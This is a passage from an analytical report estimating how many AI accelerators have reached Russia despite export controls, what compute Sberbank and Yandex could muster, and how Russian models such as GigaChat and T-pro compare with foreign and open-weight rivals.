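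An advertisement does not prove a delivery, because a reseller may list stock it only hopes to obtain. But WireScreen also found trade records of Runli Tech shipping chips and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. WireScreen sells trade data to companies that need to comply with export rules, so it too gains from attention to smuggling.

Kodik's decline may owe something to Russian rules. On 27 May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Trade removed a group of computer brands from the list of permitted parallel imports. www1.ru's *Asus, HP, and Intel excluded from parallel imports* (2026) names HPE, Inspur and xFusion among them, all of which make servers. Any of their machines that still reach Russia without the maker's consent are no longer legal parallel imports, so a count of parallel imports could miss them. In October CNews blamed the ministry's import limits for a shortage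 of memory and other equipment that hit data centres first. Parallel imports of all goods were already shrinking. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that they fell by 45 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025, to $20.9 billion, a much smaller drop than Kodik's 95 per cent.

Another Russian supplier, Gigant Computer Systems, told customers in October 2026 that demand for AI hardware was starting to exceed the supply of GPU servers, according to CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026). Rising demand can cause a shortage even when deliveries are steady, so this does not confirm Kodik's numbers.

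### When customs data and sellers disagree

Customs counts can differ widely from the supply on the market, as they did for ordinary processors. Russian customs data recorded imports of 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000, yet Russian sellers reported plentiful supply.

Old stock could explain part of this. But if Russians had kept buying at the earlier rate, sellers would have needed half a million processors in stock to get through the year, and they could not have done the same in 2025. Weak demand could also explain part of it, because stock lasts longer when few people are buying. Sellers may also have overstated their supplies to reassure customers.

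A better explanation is that many processors entered Russia uncounted. 2024 is the first year for which the Kyiv researchers consider the unofficial customs records incomplete. Processors could also have come through Kazakhstan or Belarus, or inside finished computers, which importers declare as computers. These gaps would make imports appear to collapse even if supply had barely changed. The 37,000 figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

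The accelerator records have the same gaps, so the recorded fall of 84 or 95 per cent may also exaggerate the true one. But sellers called ordinary processors plentiful, while Kodik and Gigant both report that GPU servers are scarce. Sellers can claim a shortage to win business, but Yury Podorozhnyy and the Moscow executive who spoke to the Journal gave the same account in 2025, and neither was selling servers. Accelerators are probably much harder to get than ordinary processors, though nobody knows by how much.

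### The comparison with China

The United States also bars sales of its best accelerators to China, and smuggling there happens on a far larger scale. Grunewald (2026) collects the main cases in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* In one, two people who know an alleged broker said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion.

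In another case, the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips to Southeast Asia, and Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The research group Epoch AI added up the smuggling allegations known by the end of 2025, and the total was equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made domestically.

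On these figures, the broker's shipments alone were about 77 times the 3,100 accelerators that Yle's total could have bought. China's economy is only eight or nine times the size of Russia's, so Russia would be getting far fewer smuggled chips relative to the size of its economy. If Kodik's figure of 16,000 for 2024 is right, the gap is much smaller, because the broker's 240,000 is only 15 times as many. The broker's shipments may also have taken more than a year, which would narrow the annual gap further.

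The comparison also mixes two kinds of evidence, because most of the Chinese figures come from insiders and investigators, while Yle relied on customs records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched government records for restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China and found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million. Comparing only documented shipments would give Russia eight times as many smuggled chips as China, which is absurd. C4ADS searched only six months of records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in them, and it says its total is almost certainly too low. Yle's €100 million also comes from records, so the true total could be higher.

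Russian importers also have to outbid Chinese ones for the same stock. Runli Tech's servers were in Malaysia, where smugglers also get chips for China. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries, mainly because chips were leaking to China. WireScreen quotes Runli Tech warning its Russian customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export".

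### How many chips

None of the sources counts data-centre accelerators directly. The table converts their figures into accelerators, assuming eight per server where a source gives only the number of servers, and $35,000 per accelerator where it gives only a monetary value.

| Evidence | Period | Accelerators implied | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yle's customs total | February 2022 to late 2026 | About 3,100 | Too high because it includes other Nvidia goods, too low because it misses undeclared ones |
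| Kodik's "thousands" of servers | 2024 | 16,000 or more | Too high if many servers held fewer or cheaper chips |
| Kodik's "tens" of servers | 2026 | 160 to 800 | Too low if it omits goods outside legal parallel import |
| Runli Tech's advertisement | October 2026 | 640 | Too high if the servers went elsewhere or never existed |

If a third of Yle's total was spent on accelerators and the records missed little, Russia has received about a thousand accelerators since the invasion. If Kodik's 2024 figure refers to servers with eight accelerators each, and 2023 and 2025 were similar, the total is around 50,000. The lower part of that range is more likely, because the upper part depends on one company's undefined "thousands", while the trade statistics point to a shortage and most people in the business describe one. For 2026 alone, the evidence fits anything from fewer than 200 accelerators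 to perhaps 2,000.

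## Working out what Russia's chips can do

The models Russian companies could train depend on how many accelerators are available, how fast they are, and how long the chips' owner can keep them on one job.

The most specific figure for a single owner is the roughly 9,000 GPUs that Sberbank had reportedly gathered since February 2022. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) attributes the number to an unnamed expert with inside knowledge of the bank. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, the US-funded broadcaster that published the article, could not confirm it, and the article does not give the type of chip.

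The figure of 9,000 accelerators for Sberbank is hard to reconcile with Yle's customs search, as is Kodik's count of servers for 2024. At $35,000 each, the accelerators would cost $315 million, about three times Yle's total for the whole country. Sberbank may have bought many cheaper cards, or the customs records may miss most of the trade.

The figure also dates from February 2025. Russian companies keep details of their data centres confidential, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, so the bank's present stock is uncertain. But even if Sberbank had bought all of the roughly 2,000 accelerators that may have entered Russia in 2026, its stock would have grown by less than a quarter that year, so 9,000 is still a reasonable starting point for rough estimates.

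### From chips to compute

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, just over three times that of the A100. At 40 per cent of its peak, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. If all of Sberbank's chips were H100s, they would do 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, and a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 325 days. If they were all A100s, the same run would take nearly three years.

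| Chips | Where the number comes from | Operations in 90 days | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Low estimate of all Russian imports since the invasion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| 3,600 H100s | Yle's $108 million, all spent on H100s at $30,000 each | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| 9,000 A100s | Sberbank's reported stock, if all A100s | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |
| 9,000 H100s | Sberbank's reported stock, if all H100s | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 325 days |
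| 32,500 H100s | The number that finishes the run in 90 days | 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| 50,000 H100s | High estimate of all Russian imports since the invasion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 59 days |

The table relies on assumptions that favor Russia: that each group of chips sits in one place, has fast links, and does nothing else. The 50,000 chips in the high estimate would be spread across many owners and buildings, so nobody could use them all for one training run.

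The 40 per cent is also an assumption. Accelerators spend more time waiting for one another if a company has slow links or little experience of large clusters. They might then reach only 20 per cent, and 9,000 H100s would need 650 days for the frontier run instead of 325.

A developer can also train faster by using less precise numbers. The rated speeds here are for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training. An H100 can run up to twice as fast with an 8-bit format called FP8, which the A100's hardware doesn't support. In the best case, a 90-day frontier run using FP8 would need about 16,000 H100s instead of 32,500.

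Sberbank used FP8 at every stage of training *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, one of its 2026 models, according to the technical description it published with the model. FP8 training makes little sense on A100s, and Russia's pre-war supercomputers are older than the A100's successor, the H100. Sberbank therefore probably trained the model on newer accelerators outside those machines, either in Russia or abroad. The description does not name them.

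### Why 9,000 chips may do the work of fewer

Sberbank's 9,000 GPUs are probably a mix of different types, because a buyer who depends on middlemen takes what they can supply. Mixing types wastes speed in training. At the end of each training step, the GPUs must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can continue, so if each gets the same amount of work, the faster ones finish early and wait.

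Suppose the bank has 6,000 A100s and 3,000 H100s. Their rated speeds add up to 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a training run gives every chip an equal share of the work, each H100 slows to the pace of an A100, and the total drops to 2.8 × 10¹⁸. The H100s alone would be slightly faster than that. Engineers can give the H100s more work, but that is difficult to balance across thousands of machines. It is simpler to train only on the H100s and use the A100s for experiments or for answering customers.

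Breakdowns reduce the stock further. Dobrynin writes that Nvidia does not honour warranties on chips imported to Russia this way, and The Russia Program says data centres built from grey imports are more expensive and less reliable than those in countries without sanctions. If 5 per cent of the 9,000 chips failed each year and the bank could not replace them, about 7,700 would remain after three years.

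The interruptions might slow training more than the loss of the chips themselves. At the same failure rate, a training run on all 9,000 chips would lose a chip more than once a day. Each time, engineers would have to swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. A company with a supplier under contract can replace the spare within days. One that waits six months for a delivery, as Kodik says its customers now do, has to hold back more of its chips as spares or take parts from other servers. The 5 per cent failure rate is only an illustration, and a well-run Russian data centre might have a lower one.

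Older chips are less efficient even when they still work. An A100 uses nearly twice as much electricity per operation as the newer H100, which is a serious drawback in Russia, where grid capacity is short.

### A check against GigaChat

Sberbank's published models provide a check on these estimates. Of the models Sberbank says it trained from scratch, GigaChat 3 Ultra is the newest with a published size and amount of training data. Its entry in SourceForge's software directory, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, lists 702 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens.

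GigaChat 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its many parts. About 36 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, and only those count in the formula:

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 702 billion parameters would give an answer nearly 20 times too high. Sberbank's description of a later version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, confirms both parameter counts. The number of tokens is less certain because it comes only from the directory entry.

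At 40 per cent of peak speed, this run would need about 980 H100s or 3,100 A100s for 90 days. Sberbank's reported stock would have been more than enough, even if the chips were all A100s. But the model's existence does not confirm the reported size of that stock, because Sberbank could have trained it with 1,000 H100s.

The estimate casts doubt on a claim by The Russia Program that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. A thousand H100s is about the lowest plausible total for Russian imports since the invasion, so a company that got most of them could have done this run. The Russia Program also says that some prominent models from Sberbank and Yandex are reportedly built on Chinese ones. The estimate shows that a lack of chips would not have prevented Sberbank from training a model of this size, but it can't show where a particular model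 came from.

The bank's newer models do not seem to need vastly more computation to train. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active. Its description gives no token count, but training it on the same 14 trillion tokens would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than its predecessor took. It would have needed almost 600 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

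Sberbank unveiled GigaChat 4 in November 2026. The press release, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), gives neither the model's size nor its training data, so an estimate has to start from the development cost. Three days before the launch, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) that Sberbank was about to present the largest Russian language model, presumably GigaChat 4. Experts put its development cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or roughly $50 million to $75 million.

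If Sberbank had spent all of that on H100 time at $3 an hour, it would have bought between 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure is probably lower, because the budget also had to cover staff and data, and chip time is likely to cost more in Russia. Even at half the hourly price, the total would stay below 10²⁶.

### How much compute the frontier needs

The frontier itself may take less compute than these comparisons assume. Most of the Claude models that the American AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That article is a Chinese account of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. These figures include reinforcement learning, the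 later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

On this evidence, Russia's disadvantage in a single training run is smaller than its shortage of chips suggests. Dobrynin notes that Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024, about 55 times the roughly 9,000 that Sberbank had reportedly gathered in three years. Yet in 90 days, 9,000 H100s could do more than a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and 9,000 A100s could do about an eleventh. Microsoft also buys chips for its cloud customers, so the ratio only loosely measures the gap between the two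 companies as AI developers.

A developer can make its models more capable without improving pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic measures pretraining by its loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, as 机器之心 reports, but their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability rose from 130 to 140.5. The improvement must have come mostly from later work such as reinforcement learning, which also requires compute because the model has to produce many attempts at each task.

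To repeat what Anthropic did with the same amount of compute, a Russian company would need the same algorithms, and frontier companies keep many of theirs secret. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If he is right, a company without them would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match a run of 10²⁶ that used them, which would take 9,000 H100s more than two and a half years.

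Some of these methods also work less well in small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but three quarters in a run of 10²⁵. If the newest algorithms behave the same way, a company limited to runs of 10²⁴ would get only part of their benefit, even if it knew how they worked.

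Kaplan also did not say that every leading model stayed under 10²⁶ operations. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest, in the Mythos and Fable series, used more. He infers this from prices and likely profit margins, so his figures are much weaker evidence than a statement from the company that trained the models. Anthropic has an interest in the subject too, because its disclosure supports a request it has been making to lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. But it would gain little by inventing a figure that outside evaluators with access to the company could check.

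### Compute for research

Before the final training run, researchers test many ideas in smaller runs to find the few that help. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data.

Suppose a Russian team is preparing a training run the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra's and first tests 100 ideas, each with a fiftieth of the final run's compute. Together, the tests use twice as much compute as the final run. They would take almost six months on 1,000 H100s. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish them in under two days and use the rest of that time to test thousands more ideas.

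Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a sense of the effect:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with the same staff as a rival but a hundredth of the compute would improve its algorithms about an eighth as fast. The exponents in the formula behind this estimate are rough modelling choices, and they are less reliable for a difference as large as a hundredfold. But the formula's reasoning is sound, because researchers need compute to test which of their ideas work.

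Russian companies can avoid using some of this research compute by copying published methods. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, for instance, uses a memory-saving technique called multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published. Sberbank still had to adapt the technique but not discover it. A shortage of research compute therefore hurts most where foreign companies keep their methods secret, and a company needs those secret methods to reach the frontier.

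The formula for a training run also leaves out the large amount of computing used to produce training data. Sberbank says that the training data for *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, a smaller model in the same family, included about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that a model wrote. If a model as large as GigaChat 3 Ultra had written them, that would have added about 13 per cent to the operations in the main run. But it would have kept the chips busy for about half as long as the main run did, assuming, as earlier, that inference runs at 10 per cent of peak speed.

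### Compute for answering users

A company that offers its model to the public also has to set chips aside for inference. In a hypothetical example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an AI company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. The example illustrates a proposed disclosure form.

If Sberbank divided 9,000 A100s in the same way, it would have 5,760 for improving its models. Half of those could do 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, close to the estimate for GigaChat 3 Ultra. Giving half to one run is a guess, but if it is right, Sberbank could plausibly have trained a model of that size and still had chips for experiments and customers.

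The remaining 19 per cent comes to 1,710 A100s for inference. Giving 30 million people ten 300-token replies each per day from a model like GigaChat 3 Ultra would take about 2,400 A100s, if they ran at 10 per cent of peak speed. The 1,710 could serve about 21 million people, or fewer in practice, because people send more requests at some hours than at others. About 760 H100s could serve all 30 million.

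Memory also limits which models a server can run. A mixture-of-experts model calculates with a small part of its parameters at a time, but the server has to hold all of them. At 8 bits each, the 702 billion parameters of GigaChat 3 Ultra take up 702 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has only 640, so each copy of the model needs two servers. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra takes up 432 gigabytes and fits on one, which is especially useful to a company that cannot easily buy more servers.

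Demand per user is also growing. According to ITWeb, GigaChat 4 can work on a task in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. If each step produced 1,000 tokens, one task would use as many tokens as 333 ordinary replies. Running a model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra, 1,710 A100s could serve 21 million chat users or complete only about 640,000 such tasks a day.

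## Checking whether open-weight models fill the gap

A Russian company that cannot buy enough accelerators to train a strong model can download one instead. The Russia Program calls the open-weight models of DeepSeek and Alibaba "an obvious way out" for Russia. The argument assumes that strong models are free to download and that adapting one to Russian takes little compute. If both assumptions hold, a ban on training chips no longer determines what a country can do with AI.

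Strong models are available for free. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper by the T-Bank group's AI developers, reports that R1 scored 80 per cent on a Russian version of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's closed o4-mini scored 77 per cent. Closed models have improved since then, and the best open ones trail them by some months. A country that relies on downloaded models therefore starts some months behind, and adapting them takes more time. Yandex introduced its Alice AI model about six months after Alibaba released the Qwen model it was built on.

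### How T-Bank adapted Qwen

T-Bank's developers, who publish as T-Tech, built T-pro 2.0 from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Qwen handles Russian inefficiently because it splits the average word in Russian Wikipedia into 3.12 tokens, against 1.68 in English, and each token takes compute to process. T-Tech replaced 34,000 of Qwen's rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones, which cut the Russian average to 2.38 tokens per word.

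T-Tech then trained T-pro further on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers, about half of them in Russian. A larger Qwen model wrote the answers. For the next stage, fine-tuning, that model or DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight candidate answers to each general question, and a scoring model picked the best. Fine-tuning on about 500,000 such examples took nine hours on 32 H100s. Finally, T-pro answered each of 100,000 prompts 16 times, and T-Tech trained it to make the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

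Training on the 40 billion tokens took about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations by the formula for training compute, or a week on 32 H100s. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes 900 times as much compute and would have taken the same 32 chips 17 years. At $3 an hour per chip, T-Tech's training would cost about $16,000 and Alibaba's about $15 million. Writing the answers also took compute, but it would have added only another week even if the larger Qwen model had written all 40 billion tokens.

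T-Bank's claimed saving of up to 90 per cent is therefore believable, though it greatly understates the saving on compute alone. The remaining tenth is probably mostly staff, data and testing, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Some of the compute also went on experiments that aren't part of the final recipe. For example, T-Tech trained a second version on a different mix of 40 billion tokens, and it did worse at mathematics. T-Tech's earlier model, *T-pro-it-1.0*, had needed 140 billion tokens of further training on top of Qwen 2.5.

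Even this approach relied on H100s, which the controls cover. But T-Tech needed only four H100 servers, which a single middleman could supply.

### What the adaptation changed

T-Tech tested T-pro 2.0 against the original Qwen and against GigaChat 2 Max, then Sberbank's best model. The scores are out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 | GigaChat 2 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA (general Russian-language tasks) | 58.2 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
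| WildChat Hard Ru (difficult requests from Russian users) | 59.6 | 72.6 | 10.1 |
| ruMMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 67.7 | 69.7 | 64.9 |
| ruAIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 62.5 | 64.6 | 6.2 |
| ruGPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6 | 59.1 | 47.5 |

The adaptation made Qwen much better at conversation in Russian but barely changed its mathematics or science. Those abilities came from Alibaba's training, and they explain why T-Tech's adapted model scored ten times as high as Sberbank's flagship, GigaChat 2 Max, in competition mathematics. GigaChat 2 Max had no comparable training in step-by-step reasoning, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 6.9 on the same test. T-Tech ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the scores that show no gain over Qwen do not favor its model.

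Teaching a foreign model more about Russia takes far more compute. Yandex built its October 2025 Alice AI LLM by training Qwen3-235B-A22B on "several trillion" more tokens, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by the company's Alice AI team. The Qwen model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so training it on 3 trillion tokens would have taken about 4 × 10²³ operations, 50 times T-Tech's figure. That would be enough to train a smaller model from scratch, as Yandex did in 2026. The smaller model uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

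The smaller model does better than its predecessor on most of Yandex's tests. It scored 91.1 per cent against 72.6 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 86.5 against 81.2 on a benchmark of Russian cultural knowledge. It also uses a seventh as many parameters per token, so each answer takes less chip time. Yandex used a downloaded model to get a large model to market in 2025, but by late 2026 it no longer needed a download for a model of this size.

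### Which models have foreign foundations

The Russia Program reports that Yandex and Sberbank have built models on Chinese ones. Yandex's own statements confirm this, but Sberbank's contradict it. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima says that "some leading Russian models" are based on Chinese ones, without naming any.

| Model | Introduced | Starting point | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
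| T-pro 1.0 | 2024 | Qwen 2.5 | T-Tech |
| T-pro 2.0 | 2025 | Qwen3-32B | T-Tech |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2025 | Trained from scratch | T-Tech, a competitor |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yandex |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | Trained from scratch | Yandex |
| GigaChat-A3B | By mid-2025 | Trained from scratch | Sberbank's developers |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 2025 | Trained from scratch | Sberbank |
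| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | Sberbank's own pretraining run | Sberbank |

In *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sberbank's developers describe how they trained their open 20-billion-parameter model on 9.5 trillion tokens, and complain that Yandex had not explained how it trained its models. Yandex has since openly acknowledged drawing on Qwen, which makes its claim to have trained the 2026 model from scratch more credible.

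Sberbank published versions of both GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4 saved during training, so its claim can be checked. A sufficiently early version would show whether the claim is true, because a model copied from a Chinese one would write well from the start.

The newest GigaChat is also about the size one would expect from Sberbank's known resources. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, uses about 41 billion for each token, and had a training target of about 20 trillion tokens. Training to that target would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,600 H100s could perform in 90 days. Alibaba used more than that to train Qwen3-32B, so by downloading it for free, T-Bank got the results of a larger training run than Sberbank's largest.

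A model trained from scratch can still depend on foreign research. GigaChat 4 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant parts of a text instead of going through all of it for every token. The new Yandex model uses Kimi Delta Attention, a method from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### How far behind Russian models are

In December 2025, the Higher School of Economics estimated a lag of three to five years. ChatGPT was three years old at the time, so the estimate, read literally, means that Russian models had at best just reached the level of the first ChatGPT. The best Russian model ranked 25th on LM Arena that month, behind even old versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which also suggests a long lag.

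Scores on the MERA test suggest a shorter lag. Sberbank's GigaChat 2 Max scored 67.0 in 2025, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 64.2. *GigaChat Family* dates its version of GigaChat 2 Max to March 2025, so the lag on these tasks was about ten months. But on difficult requests from Russian users, T-Tech gave GPT-4o 41.4 points and GigaChat 2 Max only 10.1. LM Arena's user ratings are closer to T-Tech's test than to MERA, so GigaChat 2 Max's low place in the arena and its good MERA score can both be right. The Higher School of Economics may also have counted factors besides model quality, such as hardware and the use of AI in the economy.

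Sberbank's models improved quickly in 2026. By the bank's own tests, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* averaged 60.1 points, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from December 2025. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2, which measures how well a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. GigaChat scored 13.5 per cent and DeepSeek 29.2 per cent.

In September 2026 Sberbank added a version that reasons step by step. Dexter (2026), in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, presented it as Russia's answer to two models that were by then well over a year old. A headline is weak evidence, but few companies would want that comparison if their model could match a newer rival.

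GigaChat 4, with its ability to work on a task alone for hours, followed on 26 November. The announcement in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) acknowledges that the world's leading models could already work this way. Antipov gives the main results:

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 64.7% | 80.9% | – |
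| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 30.3% | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | – | 23.9% | 43.4% |

The figures for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra are higher than those in Sberbank's earlier description of the model, probably because they come from the September reasoning version. On Terminal-Bench, GigaChat 4 also came within half a point of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and scored below the French Mistral 4 Large (77.8 per cent).

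Anthropic reported the same 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for its closed model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the two companies tested in similar ways, Sberbank was a year behind on that kind of work. GigaChat 4 scored little more than half as much as an open Chinese model on the academic questions, which suggests a longer lag there. Sberbank ran all the GigaChat tests using its own methods. Developers can also train a model for popular coding tests more easily than they can fill gaps in its knowledge.

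Yandex's results have a similar bias. Its new model beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two tests of Russian facts, by 86.5 per cent to 83.2 and by 67.9 to 65.4. Yandex wrote both tests, partly from what people ask its search engine and assistant. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 89.4 and Yandex's model 79.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also one of DeepSeek's smaller models, so these results give little evidence of how Yandex's model compares with the most capable models.

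A lag of one to two years fits this evidence better than the Higher School of Economics' estimate of three to five years or the six months that Russian industry leaders claimed in 2025. In June 2026, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that the first systems the bank offered abroad might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, according to the Atlantic Council. It is harder to say whether the gap has narrowed since 2025, because the arena ranking from that year and Sberbank's 2026 tests measure different things.

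### What a download cannot replace

Every downloaded model needs accelerators to run. T-Tech's public demonstration of T-pro 2.0 used one H100 for about 20 simultaneous users. At that rate, a service with 2,000 simultaneous users would need 100 H100s, three times as many as the fine-tuning used.

Better software reduces the number of chips needed. T-Tech added a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which made replies 1.85 times faster on average. Together with the Cyrillic tokens, this would let a chip produce about 2.4 times as much Russian text per second, although the gain is likely to be smaller on a busy server.

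Larger models need more hardware to serve even one user. GigaChat 4, like GigaChat 3 Ultra, needs two servers per copy. An entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on the website of the Russian benchmark MERA lists 32 H100s for running the tests. Sberbank also released a 37-billion-parameter version of GigaChat 4 that runs on one H100, so a company with few chips can still use a recent model, though a weaker one.

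It is also hard to add abilities through fine-tuning that the original developer left out. T-Tech expected T-pro 2.0 to be no better than Qwen at using software tools, and perhaps slightly worse, because it had not trained the model to use them. Yandex found that training on examples of reasoning alone did not make its model good at using tools. Adding examples of tool use during pretraining improved the results of later training. A company that only fine-tunes has to wait for a foreign developer to include such examples in pretraining.

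Russian companies can keep using models they have already downloaded, but Alibaba or DeepSeek could keep its next model closed. Russian companies would then be left with the last open one while closed models improved. Slower progress in China would have a similar effect. The United States has been restricting Chinese companies' access to accelerators, including those in data centres outside China since November 2026. If this delays Chinese models, it also delays the Russian models built on them, so controls aimed at China could limit Russian AI more than some of the controls aimed at Russia.

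Foreign training also affects a model's answers. The Russia Program notes that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. Developers can change such answers through fine-tuning if they know to look for them. T-Tech may have added more Chinese influence than it removed, since Qwen and DeepSeek models generated most of the answers it used for training.

### Buying access to closed models

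Russians also use closed models, which they cannot download. To Vima reports that Russian bank cards no longer work abroad, so people pay for ChatGPT with cards issued in Kazakhstan, Armenia or the United Arab Emirates, with gift cards, or through middlemen who advertise on Telegram. The models run on the provider's accelerators abroad, so users don't need their own.

Government officials seem to have adopted the practice too. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in December 2025 Igor Ashmanov, a Russian technology entrepreneur, warned President Putin's human rights council that officials were using Western models for daily work and would leak state secrets. Ashmanov campaigns for Russia to control its own internet, so he has reason to stress the danger, but his warning would make little sense if Russian models were good enough for the officials.

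Purchased subscriptions help individuals much more than they help companies or the army. A programmer or an official with a working subscription is hardly affected by Russia's shortage of chips. But a bank can't safely build a service for millions of customers on accounts that the provider may close at any time, and it would have to send its customers' data to an American company.

### "Sovereign" and "national" models

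For years, an AI model built on foreign open-source code could count as Russian in the state's register of domestic software. A product qualified if a Russian owner controlled it and licence payments abroad stayed below 30 per cent of revenue, and open-source code costs nothing to license. The Russia Program says that stricter criteria, including separate ones for AI, began to close this loophole in March 2026.

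The AI law that Putin signed on 26 July 2026 covers models with at least one billion parameters and creates two categories. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences, as long as the Russian developer controls them. Both kinds must also pass a state check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law took effect on 1 September, but the detailed rules on which large models qualify follow in March 2027.

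T-pro 2.0 and the 2025 Alice model could qualify as national at best, because neither company can repeat Alibaba's training of Qwen. GigaChat 4 and Yandex's new model have a better claim to being sovereign. Their status may depend largely on how strictly officials interpret "fully reproducible", since repeating GigaChat 4's training would again require about 1,600 H100s for three months.

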